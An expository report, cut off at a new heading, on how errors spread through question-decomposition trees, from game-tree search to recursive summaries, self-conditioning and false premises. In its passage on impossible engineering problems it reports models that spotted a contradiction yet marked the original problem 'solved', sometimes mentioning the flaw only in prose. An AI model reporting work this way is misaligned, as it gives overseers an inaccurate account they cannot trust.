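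Pearl (1981), in *Heuristic Search Theory*, pointed out that minimax takes the minimum or maximum of the estimates as if they were the true values, when it should estimate the minimum or maximum of the true values. Suppose one plan needs two things that are each 60% likely, and another needs one thing that is 50% likely and one that is 90% likely. The first plan is better if each plan is judged by its least likely part (60% against 50%), but if the parts are independent, the second is more likely to work (45% against 36%). Nau tried a rule that multiplies the probabilities. It removed the pathology in the board-splitting game and chose correctly more often, but it won only slightly more games than minimax in a tournament of 3,200 games.

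### Why chess programs could search deeper

Nau suspected that the board-splitting game was too random. In chess, a strong position mostly leads to other strong positions, whereas in Pearl's game the two halves of a board are unrelated. So he kept the rules and changed how he filled the board. He gave each move in the tree +1 or −1 at random, and made a final square a one if the moves leading to it added up to more than zero. Neighbouring squares then tended to have the same value, because most of the moves leading to them were the same. With 14 moves to go, the share of correct choices now rose with search depth, from 88% at one move to 98% at twelve.

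The change here was in the dependence between the *true values* of sibling positions, which is different from errors that occur together. This dependence helps because of masking. In a part of the tree where every position is won, an OR is wrong only if all its inputs are wrong. The ANDs in between still let errors through, but the ORs stop most of them. With two options per move, an error rate of 10% falls to 2% after two levels and 0.08% after four. Where every position is lost, the ANDs stop the errors instead, and the rates are 3.6% and 0.5%. The damage comes from parts of the tree where every move offers a mix of good and bad options.

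Other explanations don't require siblings to be similar. According to Nau, Pearl found that in one class of games, deeper search helps only if the error of the estimates falls by more than half with each further level. Nau reports that Pearl also found that the pathology disappears if some games end early, at random points throughout the tree, because the outcomes of finished games are known for certain and so these leaves have no error. *Why Minimax Works* (Lustrek, Gams and Bratko, 2005) argues that making errors less likely in deeper searches is enough to avoid the pathology, without any special property of the tree.

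In *Search versus Knowledge*, Sadikov, Bratko and Kononenko studied the chess endgame of king and rook against king. They concluded that dependence between siblings, even together with plenty of chances to blunder, was not sufficient to explain the success of minimax. They also found that minimax with noisy estimates biased the values it passed up the tree. As Zuckerman and colleagues describe the result, the values could become less accurate with depth while the choice of move improved, because a bias shared by all the options leaves their order intact. A decomposition tree may therefore rank options well even when its subanswers are all wrong in the same direction, but this does not help when the task is to decide whether an option is good enough.

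The effect also occurs outside artificial games. In *When is it better not to look ahead?*, Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010) found it in two chess endgames, a modified version of the African board game kalah and the 8-puzzle, a one-player sliding-tile puzzle. According to Zuckerman and colleagues, that study found the effect in 5.5% to 9.2% of positions in the chess endgames, where deeper search still helped overall, and 19.7% of those in the puzzle. The effect was worse when there were many options, when siblings were unrelated and when estimates could take only a few values.

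Replacing the maximum and minimum with an average doesn't remove the problem. Nguyen and Ramanujan (2024), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, studied a popular method that scores a move by averaging the results of everything it has explored below that move. They proved that the method can get worse with more search even if it evaluates every position perfectly, provided that it explores too evenly and every mistake in the game is fatal. With two options per move, the positions one move after a winning choice are all won, compared with half of those one move after a losing choice. Two levels further down, the shares are 75% and 62.5%, and after another two they are 69% and 66%, so the averages barely distinguish the winning choice from the losing one even though the leaves contain no errors.

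### Choosing forms that tolerate error

Zuckerman and colleagues used their formulas to build a search method that tracks an estimated error for each value. Where the method estimates that a direct judgement of a position is more reliable than the value passed up from below, it uses the direct judgement. In 5,000 board-splitting games with judgements that were wrong 20% of the time, it made over 20% more correct choices than minimax at a depth of seven. It also beat minimax at kalah at every depth they tried. Someone designing a decomposition tree can likewise have some questions answered both directly and through subquestions, to see where splitting helps. Zuckerman and colleagues acknowledge that the method is weakened by treating errors as independent, since a judgement that is wrong about one position is probably wrong about the positions that follow from it.

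Some questions can be answered correctly even when several of the sub-answers are wrong. "Is there a flight under €200 on any of these days?" can withstand many failed searches, as long as one search succeeds and somebody can check the fare. For "Are all twelve invoices correct?", finding one real mistake is enough, so if several invoices are wrong, some can be missed. If all twelve are correct, a single false alarm gives the wrong answer, and with a 10% chance of a false alarm per invoice, at least one occurs 72% of the time. Rechecking each reported mistake then helps far more than rechecking the invoices that passed. Errors also matter less in comparisons with a wide margin, and an error of €1,000 in the price of the electric car did not change the result. Almost any error will make an exact total, a parity or a long itinerary wrong.

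A designer can also change how the answers are combined. Suppose a "yes" needs three things to be true, and the designer has each checked in two independent ways, accepting a "yes" from either. If all three are true and each check is wrong 10% of the time, the error rate falls from 27% to 3%, but the tree needs twice as many leaves. It also gives more false yeses. If one of the three things is false, the original tree wrongly answers "yes" 8% of the time and the new one 19%. The change makes sense for a family that would hate to miss a bargain, but much less for one whose landlord would make it remove the charger after a wrong "yes".

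## What happened to accuracy when trees were made deeper or wider

The formulas so far predict what happens in a tree with a known shape and known error rates. Few researchers have built the same tree at several depths or breadths and compared the answers. An early attempt used people, and most later ones used language models.

### Film reviews judged one step at a time

In 2020 Ought published an experiment called *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*. An expert read a Roger Ebert film review and wrote a claim about it that was either almost certainly true or almost certainly false, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert then built a case for the claim, true or not, from subclaims and short quotations. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine each step.

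The judges never saw the review. At depth 0 they saw only the claim, and at depth 1 they saw the claim with quotations for and against it. At depth 2, where the trees had 4.2 steps on average, each judge saw one step. Some judges estimated how likely a subclaim was, given the quotations, and others estimated how likely the main claim was if all its subclaims were true. Ought combined the steps with an AND rule, accepting a claim only if every step passed.

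At least four judges gave a probability for each step. A step passed if a given percentile of those probabilities reached a threshold. Ought chose the percentile and the threshold separately for each depth, after seeing the data, to accept as many true claims as possible while keeping more than 80% of the accepted claims true.

| Depth | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
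| 0 | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 0.69 |

The main analysis covers 49 trees, though the counts at depths 0 and 1 add up to 51. Judges were right about 33 of 51 claims (0.65) at depth 1 and 34 of 49 (0.69) at depth 2, while rejecting every claim would have scored 0.51. Seeing some evidence therefore helped, but the second level made little difference. Ought says its results don't show whether the two depths differ. The comparison also favoured depth 2, because the experts were told to write claims that suited depth-2 trees, and some depth-2 judges saw more text.

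The settings mattered more than the second level did. The 0.69 came from using the 1st percentile, which is practically the most sceptical judge, and passing a step if that judge gave it more than 23%. Using the median judge and a 75% threshold on the same trees gave 0.55. Judges given the same evidence disagreed widely about the same step. They also tended to believe what they read, and for most steps their average probability was above 50% even when the claim was false. Averaging would have let many bad steps through, so the method worked best when a single sceptical judge could reject a claim.

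An AND also rejects true claims, because each extra step gives both true and false claims another chance to fail. If sound steps pass independently, accepting 10 of 24 true claims over 4.2 steps corresponds to a pass rate of about 81% per step.

To find out what had gone wrong, Ought fixed the settings at the 25th percentile and a 50% threshold, which produced 9 false positives (false claims accepted) and 12 false negatives (true claims rejected). It then counted the causes of these errors, and some trees had more than one.

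| Error | Cause | Trees |
|---|---|---|
| False claim accepted (9) | Judges overlooked that key evidence was missing | 8 |
| | A single step was too complex | 8 |
| | The evidence was ambiguous or figurative | 3 |
| | The claim was not clearly false | 3 |
| | The rebuttals were poorly chosen | 2 |
| True claim rejected (12) | The evidence was ambiguous or indirect | 6 |
| | The truth of the claim was ambiguous | 5 |
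| | The tree gave too little clear evidence | 3 |
| | The claim was poorly defined | 3 |
| | The subclaims were too specific | 3 |

One false claim was that a reviewer was glad to see a film's political statement spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread, but none covered the reason for the excitement, which was the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert couldn't point out this gap because the rules allowed only quotations as rebuttals, and no quotation would state that a subclaim was missing.

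Another false claim was that a film was about high-school activists. In the quotations, they were "kids" and "brats". Other details in the review showed that they were older (one was a college graduate), but these were too scattered to fit into a 200-character quotation. Ought expected larger trees to help with scattered evidence and hoped for trees of depth 5, but this experiment stopped at depth 2.

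### Summaries of summaries

In the example of the activists, every quotation was accurate, but the judges went wrong because they never saw the rest of the review. A tree can lose information in this way even if every statement in it is true. Combining steps usually shorten what they receive, and anything left out at one node is missing from all the nodes above it unless another branch supplies it.

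In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to summarise novels averaging more than 100,000 words. The model could read only 2,048 tokens at once, so a program cut each book into sections. The model summarised each section, then summarised groups of summaries until only one summary was left. The trees reached depth 3, and each step shortened its input by a factor of roughly five to ten.

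People rated single-step summaries against only the text the model had received, and final summaries against the whole book, which they had read. They rated the final summaries lower than those from any single step, which Wu and colleagues attributed to errors accumulating at each level. On 40 popular books from 2020, slightly more than 5% of the best model's summaries scored six out of seven, but its average score was well below that of summaries written by people.

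Wu and colleagues also saw some of the loss when they had a separate model answer questions about stories using only the summaries. The model scored 21.0 on a measure of overlap with the correct answers when it used the summaries from one level below the root, and 18.5 when it used the final summary. The last combining step therefore lowered the score by about 12%. It may not have added any false statements, since a shorter text contains the answers to fewer questions.

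Lost information can also lead to a false statement. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the main character's hand. The chapter makes clear that he means for a dance, but the model saw only the passage and wrote that he had asked for her hand in marriage. Other details seem too minor to keep at any one node. If a hundred small hints add up to a growing resentment between two characters, each chapter summary may reasonably leave them out, and the final summary then misses a main theme.

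One remedy is to add relevant passages from the source document at the merging steps. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* (2025) did this with models from the Llama 3.1 family, which made the summaries more faithful. Another is to merge fewer summaries at a time. *IOAgent* (2026), a system that diagnoses slow data access on supercomputers, gives an example with four partial diagnoses. A model dropped a finding about the order of data access and a recommended fix when it merged all four in one step, but kept the main points of all four when it merged them in pairs. The deeper tree preserved more, though this is a single example with a fairly weak model.

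### Cutting a document into more pieces

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, kept the depth at one and varied the breadth. They cut texts of 128,000 tokens into pieces, gave each piece to a worker model and had a manager model combine the answers. In their analysis, the share of the ideal score that survives is a product of three ratios:

surviving share = split × combining × workers.

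The first ratio divides the score of an ideal manager, given perfect worker answers, by the score of the true answer. It falls below 1 only if the split has destroyed information. The second compares the real manager's score with the ideal manager's when both have perfect worker answers. The third compares the real manager's score on real worker answers with its score on perfect ones.

One of Xu and colleagues' tasks, finding the second smallest number in a long list, shows how a split destroys information. The obvious instruction, to have each worker report the second smallest number in its piece, can fail. If the pieces are (1, 9) and (2, 3), the workers correctly report 9 and 3, but the answer is 2, which no manager can recover from those reports. The workers need to return their two smallest numbers, and a planner model in their system rewrites the instructions accordingly.

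The table shows results for Llama 3.1 70B on four of the six tasks. The measures differ between columns, but higher is always better.

| Pieces | Finding a number by rank | Questions about a text | Summary | Naming a masked speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no split) | 0.09 | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| 8 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| 16 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
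| 32 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| 128 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.16 | 0.04 |

On the first three tasks, a moderate number of pieces worked best. The model made more mistakes on very long inputs, so shorter pieces made the workers more accurate, but very short pieces gave each worker too little information. With eight pieces, the model found numbers far more reliably than GPT-4o, a stronger model, which scored 0.33 when it read the whole list at once. The last task is to identify a character whose name has been removed from a script. This depends on how the characters talk to each other throughout the script, and splitting the script only reduced accuracy.

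The pattern is not perfectly regular. On questions about a text, splitting into two pieces did worse than not splitting, and splitting into eight did better than either. Xu and colleagues also had no perfect worker answers to compare with, so they inferred which of the three ratios was responsible from tables like this one instead of measuring each ratio.

They also argue that splitting must outperform a single model on long enough inputs. Loss here is the negative logarithm of the surviving share. If a single model's loss grows faster than the length of the input, while each piece in a split adds at most a fixed amount of loss, then the split system scores higher beyond some length. But when loss grows in proportion to length, the score falls exponentially, as in the product formula, so the split system could outperform the single model while both score close to zero.

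### Models that call themselves

A more direct test of depth is to let a model call copies of itself and vary how deeply the calls can nest. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, store a long text in a programming environment instead of showing it to the model. The model writes code to look at parts of the text and can call other models on pieces of it. At depth 0 it makes no such calls, at depth 1 it can call ordinary models, and at greater depths the models it calls can make calls of their own. These depths are upper limits, and the model decides how deep to go within them.

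| Model | Depth limit | Questions about code | Research across 1,000 documents | Sorting and counting entries | Finding all matching pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| | 1 | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| | 2 | 66.0 | 92.0 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| | 3 | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 0 | 66.0 | 46.0 | 43.5 | 17.3 |
| | 1 | 56.0 | 44.7 | 48.0 | 23.1 |
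| | 2 | 54.0 | 68.0 | 26.0 | 19.0 |
| | 3 | 44.0 | 68.7 | 32.0 | 21.1 |

GPT-5, which used the smaller GPT-5-mini for its calls, was more accurate at greater depth on the pairs task, but its accuracy changed little beyond depth 1 on the other tasks. The pairs task requires comparing nearly every entry with every other, so there is a lot of work to delegate. But it has only 20 questions, and the counting task has 50, so differences of a few points mean little.

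Zhang and colleagues report that Qwen3-Coder does worse on average at greater depth. They attribute this to its frequent programming mistakes, which spread to the lower levels once those also have to write code. In this report's terms, going deeper raised the node error rate. But the average over the four tasks falls only from 43.0 at depth 1 to 41.5 at depth 3, and the individual scores include a drop of 16 points on counting and a gain of 24 on research. Programming mistakes alone don't explain the gain on research.

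One of Qwen3-Coder's failures happened entirely at the root. The model had sorted the entries with the help of sub-calls and stored a finished list of pairs. It then kept checking the list and redid the work several times. When told to give a final answer, it wrote a new, incorrect one instead of returning the list it had built.

*Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026) repeated two of the tests with other models. In the retrieval test, the model has to find one fact in a long text. The baseline is the ordinary model reading the text directly.

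| Model | Test | Ordinary model | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3.2 | Retrieval | 100 | 85 | 70 |
| | Sorting and counting | 0 | 42.1 | 33.7 |
| Kimi K2 | Retrieval | 100 | 90 | 90 |
| | Sorting and counting | 86.6 | 60 | 55 |

Splitting lowered accuracy on retrieval questions, where it could not have helped. In one depth-2 run, the question was about "magic numbers" hidden in the text, and DeepSeek answered with the magic numbers of nuclear physics. The average time per retrieval question rose from 3.6 seconds to 89 seconds at depth 1 and 345 seconds at depth 2.

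Wang concludes that deeper recursion makes models overthink. The evidence for a difference between depths 1 and 2 is weak, because each figure comes from a single run on 20 questions. Kimi's drop from 60 to 55 amounts to one question, and DeepSeek's drop on counting amounts to less than two. The apparent success of splitting is also doubtful. DeepSeek scored 0 as an ordinary model because the scoring didn't accept its answer format, although it had found the answers. Kimi, which didn't have this formatting problem, lost more than 26 points as soon as it began to split.

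### How many findings reach the root

Scores like these don't reveal whether a node received false answers or too few true ones. He (2026), in *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield*, looks only at the second problem. Suppose that agents at the leaves of a tree make N findings, and that an agent who receives b items passes on each of them with probability

r(b) = C × b^(−δ).

C is the chance that a single item survives when it has no competition, and δ describes how much worse the odds get as items compete for attention. In a flat tree the root receives all N findings itself, and C × N^(1−δ) of them survive. In a tree with k levels below the root and equal breadth throughout, b is N^(1/k) and each finding has to survive k times. The crowding terms multiply to N^(−δ), exactly as in the flat tree, and the number of surviving findings is

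C^k × N^(1−δ).

Smaller groups therefore bring no overall gain. They reduce crowding at each node, but a finding must pass through more nodes, and each added level multiplies its chance of surviving by C. From records of AI research agents, He estimates δ at 0.34 and C at 0.57. With these values, about 55 of 1,000 findings would survive in a flat tree, 31 in a tree with two levels and 18 in one with three. Misunderstood instructions cause a further, smaller loss, and He estimates that they affect about one delegation in sixteen.

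The estimate of C is the weak point. It comes from 550 web searches that each returned a single result, which the agent mentioned in its next turn 57% of the time. Some of the results it didn't mention were presumably useless, and it was right to drop those. The searches also didn't involve one agent passing a summary to another, so He assumes that agents drop a helper's report as often as a search result.

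The conclusion also depends on the shape of the curve. If an agent passes on nearly everything from a small group and drops items only from larger ones, a deep tree of small groups keeps more than a flat tree. He acknowledges this exception, and the diagnoses that survived merging in pairs but not in fours are consistent with it.

Depth has a different benefit in this model. A helper's mistakes can vanish with its discarded working, but a mistake in the root's context stays until the end. A flat root takes in N items and a root above k levels only N^(1/k). If each item is wrong with probability ε, the chance that the root takes in no errors is

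(1 − ε)^(N^(1/k)).

With 1,000 findings and an error rate of 2%, that is practically zero for a flat tree, 53% for two levels and 82% for three. After weighing this against the lost findings, He puts the optimum at two or three levels for realistic tasks. The optimum rises slowly, to nine levels for 10¹⁶ findings. Some depth also saves money, since long contexts are expensive. For the same money, two levels deliver more than a flat tree once there are about 400 findings.

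The benefit is probably smaller than the formula suggests. The formula gives a summary of many findings the same chance of being wrong as a single finding, although a false finding can survive into the summary and reach the root. He points out that the formula also exaggerates by counting any error at the root as total failure, when one wrong fact among many often does no harm.

### The best length for a chain of choices

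*How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari, 2026) also derives an optimal depth, but for a different kind of tree, one made up of possible lines of reasoning. At each level the model chooses one of m ways to continue, and after n choices it reaches one of N = mⁿ possible answers. Breadth here is m, the number of options at each level, not the number of subquestions. The model follows only one path, so its output is a chain.

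They argue that the chance of choosing wrongly among m options grows in proportion to m^(2/d), where d is roughly the number of independent ways in which the inputs vary. Adding up the errors over n equal choices gives a total proportional to

n × N^(2/(nd)).

Adding steps makes each choice easier but creates more chances to go wrong. The total error is smallest when each choice has e^(d/2) options, which takes (2/d) × ln N steps. With 10,000 possible answers and d = 4, choosing directly gives an error of 100 in arbitrary units. Two choices among 100 options give 20, four choices among 10 give 12.6, and 13 choices among about two give 18.5. The best number of steps is between four and five. If a problem already comes in steps with few options each, adding more steps only increases the error.

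Small models trained on artificial tasks behaved as predicted. Qwen2.5-7B and DeepSeek-V3 also made the fewest errors on mathematics problems at intermediate lengths of reasoning, except on the hardest group of competition problems, where no clear optimum appeared. Nadgir and colleagues acknowledge that these tests don't prove that an optimal length exists. The sum of the errors is only an upper limit on the true error, and the two may be lowest at different lengths.

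The result applies only partly to decomposition trees. It supports the idea that splitting helps when the pieces are much easier than the whole and stops helping when they are already easy. It doesn't cover a node that has to combine several subanswers, or one that loses information when combining them.

### How deep the tested trees were

Almost all of this evidence comes from shallow trees. Ought's judges worked at depth 2 at most, Xu and colleagues stopped at 1, and Wang stopped at 2. The book summaries reached depth 3, and the recursive models were limited to depth 3 but may not have reached it. Everyday use is shallower still. The main agent delegated work in 7.8% of the 7,244 sessions with the coding agents Claude Code and Codex that He examined, and no helper delegated further.

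Yang and colleagues prove that recursion lets a model solve more kinds of problem if its depth can increase with the size of the problem. With any fixed depth, the model can solve no more kinds than it could by managing a single context well, for instance by summarising as it goes. The proof assumes the model makes no mistakes, so it leaves open whether real models could use the extra depth reliably.

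The product formula predicts the lowest accuracy at depths that none of these studies tested. For three-way trees with 99% accuracy per node, it predicts 88% accuracy at depth 2 and 30% at depth 4. A test with 20 or 50 questions could hardly distinguish 88% from 95%, but it could easily detect a fall to 30%.

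## Why models and people accept wrong subanswers

A wrong answer at a leaf does harm only if whoever answers the node above accepts it. In the car tree, the person deciding whether the family can charge at home gets three short answers, including a false report that the landlord forbids chargers. That person could ask to see the lease, or object that a neighbour in the same building already has a charger. Most people would do neither, which is usually sensible.

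Suppose helpers answer yes-or-no questions correctly 95% of the time, while the person above them has hunches that are correct 70% of the time, and the two go wrong independently. When a hunch contradicts a subanswer, the chance that the subanswer is correct is

(0.95 × 0.30) / (0.95 × 0.30 + 0.05 × 0.70) ≈ 89%.

Anyone who rejected subanswers on a hunch would throw out about eight correct ones for every wrong one. The best policy is therefore to accept every subanswer, but this lets all the helpers' mistakes move up the tree. To stop a mistake, a node needs information about as good as the leaf's, and the question was split so that the node wouldn't need any.

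Accepting a wrong subanswer is harder to excuse when the node has enough information to spot the mistake. Most experiments on the subject give a model or a person a wrong intermediate result, usually with enough information to see that it is wrong, and count how often the error goes uncorrected.

### One wrong number

The simplest case is a counter. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had a small language model, Qwen3-8B, keep a ledger for 400 steps. At each step it received a record, processed it and wrote down how many records it had received so far. Without interference, it made no counting errors in 20 runs. Serval then changed one line of the model's earlier output at about step 100 to make the count 10 too high. All the records were still in the model's context, so it could in principle have counted them again, but in all 20 runs it continued from the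 wrong number.

When Serval put the true count in front of every later message, the model returned to the true count within two steps in every run. A single reminder worked less well. In a related experiment, irrelevant text before each message made the model lose count, and Serval gave it the true count once, right after its first mistake. In 5 of 15 runs, the model kept counting from its own wrong number and never recovered. In 4 others, it recovered but later went wrong again, but the irrelevant text continued and may have caused the new mistakes.

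This was one small model that didn't reason before answering, and as Serval points out, it was told to carry the previous count forward. A node in a decomposition tree gets much the same instruction about its subanswers.

In early experiments by the research group EleutherAI, GPT-3 worked through nested arithmetic problems such as (9 × 2 + 7) × 1 − 1 one step at a time. It often made a single mistake that carried through to the final answer. Even so, with three levels of nesting, the model was right 17% of the time when it wrote out the steps and under 2% of the time when it answered directly.

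### Mistakes that bring on new mistakes

In these cases, one mistake stays in the record, but the later steps are otherwise sound. Sinha and colleagues found that past mistakes can also make a model more likely to make new ones, an effect they call *self-conditioning*.

The researchers counted a turn in the running-total task as correct if the model correctly added the new number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. Turn accuracy therefore measures local errors and leaves out inherited ones. It fell during the task partly because the record grew longer.

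To test how much the mistakes themselves mattered, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy fell further as that share increased.

Larger models handled long histories better. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Qwen3 model, all with more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 if their history was correct. But they also got worse as the share of wrong answers in their history rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this comes from how language models learn. They are trained largely to predict how a text continues, and a text full of mistakes probably continues with more of them. Larger models are better at picking up such patterns, so making models larger may not help.

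Reasoning before answering did help. At turn 100, Qwen3 models trained to reason first were about as accurate when all their earlier answers were wrong as when all were right. This may be because their training rewarded them for getting tasks right and not only for continuing a text plausibly, or because the software deleted their reasoning from earlier turns, leaving less to influence them. Prompting an ordinary model to think step by step wasn't enough. Showing a model only its most recent turns reduced the effect of earlier errors, but this works only for tasks that don't depend on older turns.

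The researchers also read notes on failed runs by AI agents in three more realistic tests. They judged that about 20% of the failures in GAIA (research questions), 33% in WebShop (simulated online shopping) and 48% in ALFWorld (household tasks in a text-based world) resembled self-conditioning. In one of these runs, the agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. The figures are rough, since a run may contain many mistakes just because the task was hard.

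Self-conditioning makes errors at different steps of a chain occur together. Fresh contexts should protect most nodes of a tree from it, but the combining steps see subanswers, some of which are wrong. The experiment doesn't show whether three wrong subanswers would make a model as error-prone as dozens of its own wrong totals do.

Resistance to self-conditioning also doesn't prevent inherited errors. The reasoning of the Qwen3 models did not refer back to their earlier answers, so they presumably added up the numbers again, which they could do because the whole list was in view. The person who combines the answers about home charging can't recheck them this way because they don't have the lease.

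### Easier to inspect and easier to mislead

*Question decomposition improves the faithfulness of model generated reasoning* (2023) measured how often a mistake in the middle of a model's reasoning reaches the final answer. It compared three methods on 1,200 multiple-choice questions, using a model with the same base as Claude 1.3. The model either reasoned in an ordinary chain of thought, wrote subquestions and answers in a single pass, or answered each subquestion in a fresh context.

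The researchers picked a step at random and had the model insert a mistake into it. The model then rewrote all the later steps and answered the original question from the corrupted reasoning. In a separate test, the user suggested a wrong answer at the start.

| Method | Normal accuracy | Final answer changed after a corrupted step | Accuracy lost after the user's wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
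| Chain of thought | 86.0% | 9.6% | 21.3 points |
| Subquestions in one pass | 85.6% | 28.7% | 29.1 points |
| Subquestions in fresh contexts | 81.8% | 33.6% | 9.2 points |

With chain of thought, more than 90% of the corrupted steps made no difference to the answer. One likely reason is that the model often didn't need the reasoning. It was right 80% of the time when given a few example questions and no reasoning. So it could give the right answer after a faulty argument, and a reader would have learned little from the argument about how the model reached the answer.

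With fresh contexts, the answer depended much more on the written subanswers. This helps a supervisor, because correcting a bad step is only useful if it changes the answer. But it also means that a wrong step is more likely to change the answer if nothing catches it.

Fresh contexts reduce the risk shown in the last column, because the copies of the model that answer the subquestions don't see the user's wrong suggestion in the original question. Splitting made the model less vulnerable to a mistake in the question but more vulnerable to mistakes in its own subanswers.

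The 33.6% is also a rough estimate of how often a wrong subanswer changes the final answer. Suppose a question has five subquestions and each subanswer is wrong 5% of the time. If a third of the wrong subanswers change the final answer, about 8% of final answers change. The product formula, which assumes that every wrong subanswer changes the final answer, gives 23%. The estimate is rough because the inserted mistakes may be easier or harder to overlook than natural ones, and because some of the changed answers were already wrong.

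### Questions with a false premise

"The landlord forbids chargers. Can the family charge at home?" is, in effect, a question with a false premise. Models' results on such questions have changed quickly. According to The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts*, models from every company accepted the nonsensical questions in one benchmark at least half the time until the third quarter of 2025. Towards the end of that year, newer Claude models began to object more than 70% of the time. Arena, a company that compares AI models, concludes from the same benchmark that developers can train models to object, and that size and longer reasoning aren't enough by themselves.

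A model is more likely to accept an unsupported premise if it can use it to reach an answer. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (Madiraju, 2026) added invented facts to word problems that couldn't be answered without a missing number. One problem said that a man named Jones had 14 items and asked for a total in dollars. When told that Jones was born in Ohio, the model replied that the problem contained no financial information. When told that Jones sold each item for $3, it answered 42. The problem supported neither statement, but the price allowed a calculation. Across four models with 2 to 26 billion parameters, a usable premise lowered the share of replies that pointed out the missing information by 8 to 30 percentage points.

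Madiraju acknowledges that 42 is a reasonable answer if "given that" means "assume that", and nobody had told the models to reject unsupported premises, so the result shows what models do by default. This default matters in a tree because a node receives its subanswers in the same form, and they nearly always contain something usable.

Another part of the study more closely resembles the case of a model given a wrong subanswer. Madiraju took one small model's step-by-step solutions and either deleted an intermediate value or replaced it with a wrong one. The wrong value contradicted the problem, so the model could have noticed the error.

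| Position of the value | Correct final answer after deletion | Correct final answer after replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 42% | 19% |
| Middle | 78% | 23% |
| Late | 98% | 35% |

The model pointed out the wrong value only 34% of the time. A missing number prompted it to work out the value, but it could simply continue from a wrong one. If larger models behave similarly, a helper who is unsure of an answer should leave it blank, at least where the node above can work it out.

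Reasoning before answering is less useful against false claims than against self-conditioning. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) found that reasoning raised accuracy by 2 to 11% on average, but that models still failed to challenge 37 to 70% of false claims when the question presupposed them most strongly. The researchers read 240 replies that supported a false claim, and in 57% of them the model had expressed doubt in its reasoning. In most of those cases, it then made small errors while collecting evidence and built a confident argument on them. A model can check a sum by adding up the list again, but to reject a false claim it must already know that the claim is false or find evidence against it.

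Models of similar size can differ widely in how often they accept false premises. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested a model that runs on users' own devices and found that it answered 69% of 110 questions with false premises as if nothing were wrong. Comparable Gemma and Llama models did so for about 26% and 13%.

The strongest recent models do much better when the mistake contradicts the other information they have. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, gave 14 models 30 mechanics problems, each in a valid version and a version made impossible by one false statement. In one of the impossible versions, a beam rests on a bed that can push up but not pull down. A gauge shows the beam's left end moving down, but the other figures imply that it lifts. Opus 5.5, GPT-6-Astra and GPT-5.6-Sol rejected all 30 impossible problems, while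 Haiku 4.5 rejected two.

Skill at solving the problems didn't fully explain the differences. Opus 4.8 solved 19 of the 25 ordinary problems but rejected only 7 of the 30 impossible ones, while GPT-5.5 solved 16 and rejected 28. Across all 14 models, those that solved more problems also tended to reject more impossible ones, but a model's local error rate is evidently a poor predictor of how readily it accepts other people's errors.

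Three other recent models together failed to reject 12 of the 90 impossible problems. In all 12 replies the model described the contradiction, and in 11 it solved a corrected version of the problem and reported the original as "solved". In the beam problem, for example, the model ignored the gauge reading and calculated how far the end would lift. If the reading had been a wrong subanswer, ignoring it would have stopped the error from spreading, provided the model was right to blame the gauge and not one of the other figures. But in five of the 11 replies the contradiction appeared only in the prose. A node that reads only the status and the numbers would get no warning that something below it was wrong, and another branch might keep using the same reading.

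Yang and Wang later retested four models, replacing the status option "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asking the models to name the defect. Three models rejected significantly more impossible problems, but three also solved fewer valid ones.

### Workers who see earlier guesses

People also build on what they are shown. Ought's judges leaned towards believing the claims they read. In *Exploring Iterative and Parallel Human Computation Processes*, Little, Chilton and colleagues (2010) studied how seeing each other's answers affects workers. They hired people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to decipher 12 heavily blurred passages. In one version, 16 workers took turns and each saw the latest guess for every word. In the other, 16 workers each guessed without seeing anyone else's answers. For each word, the researchers took the most common guess.

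Workers who took turns did about as well as those who worked alone, getting 65% of words correct compared with 62%. One passage shows how taking turns can fail. It began "Please do not touch anything in this house", but the early workers read it as an invitation that started "Please do ask". By the eighth worker, most of the words had guesses that made some sense together. The next eight workers changed very little, and the final version had only 30% of the words right. Several people who worked alone read the same passage almost perfectly, so it was readable despite the blur.

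Workers kept the wrong guesses because they fitted together. "Please do ask" leads naturally to "anything you need", and a worker who doubted one word would have had to doubt its neighbours too. Little and colleagues observed that workers rarely abandoned earlier guesses. A worker on a different passage complained that "it's hard to see anything else but the words already there". Workers who saw earlier guesses also spent less time on the task, an average of 130 seconds compared with 159 for those who didn't.

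Seeing earlier workers' attempts did help with other tasks. When workers took turns describing a picture, the results scored 7.9 out of 10, compared with 7.4 for the best description by people working alone, mostly because the descriptions grew longer. A misread word changes how people read the words around it, whereas a clumsy sentence about a picture doesn't make the next one wrong. Little and colleagues suggested starting several separate chains and continuing only the best one, so that a bad start would spoil only one chain.

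### When following others is rational

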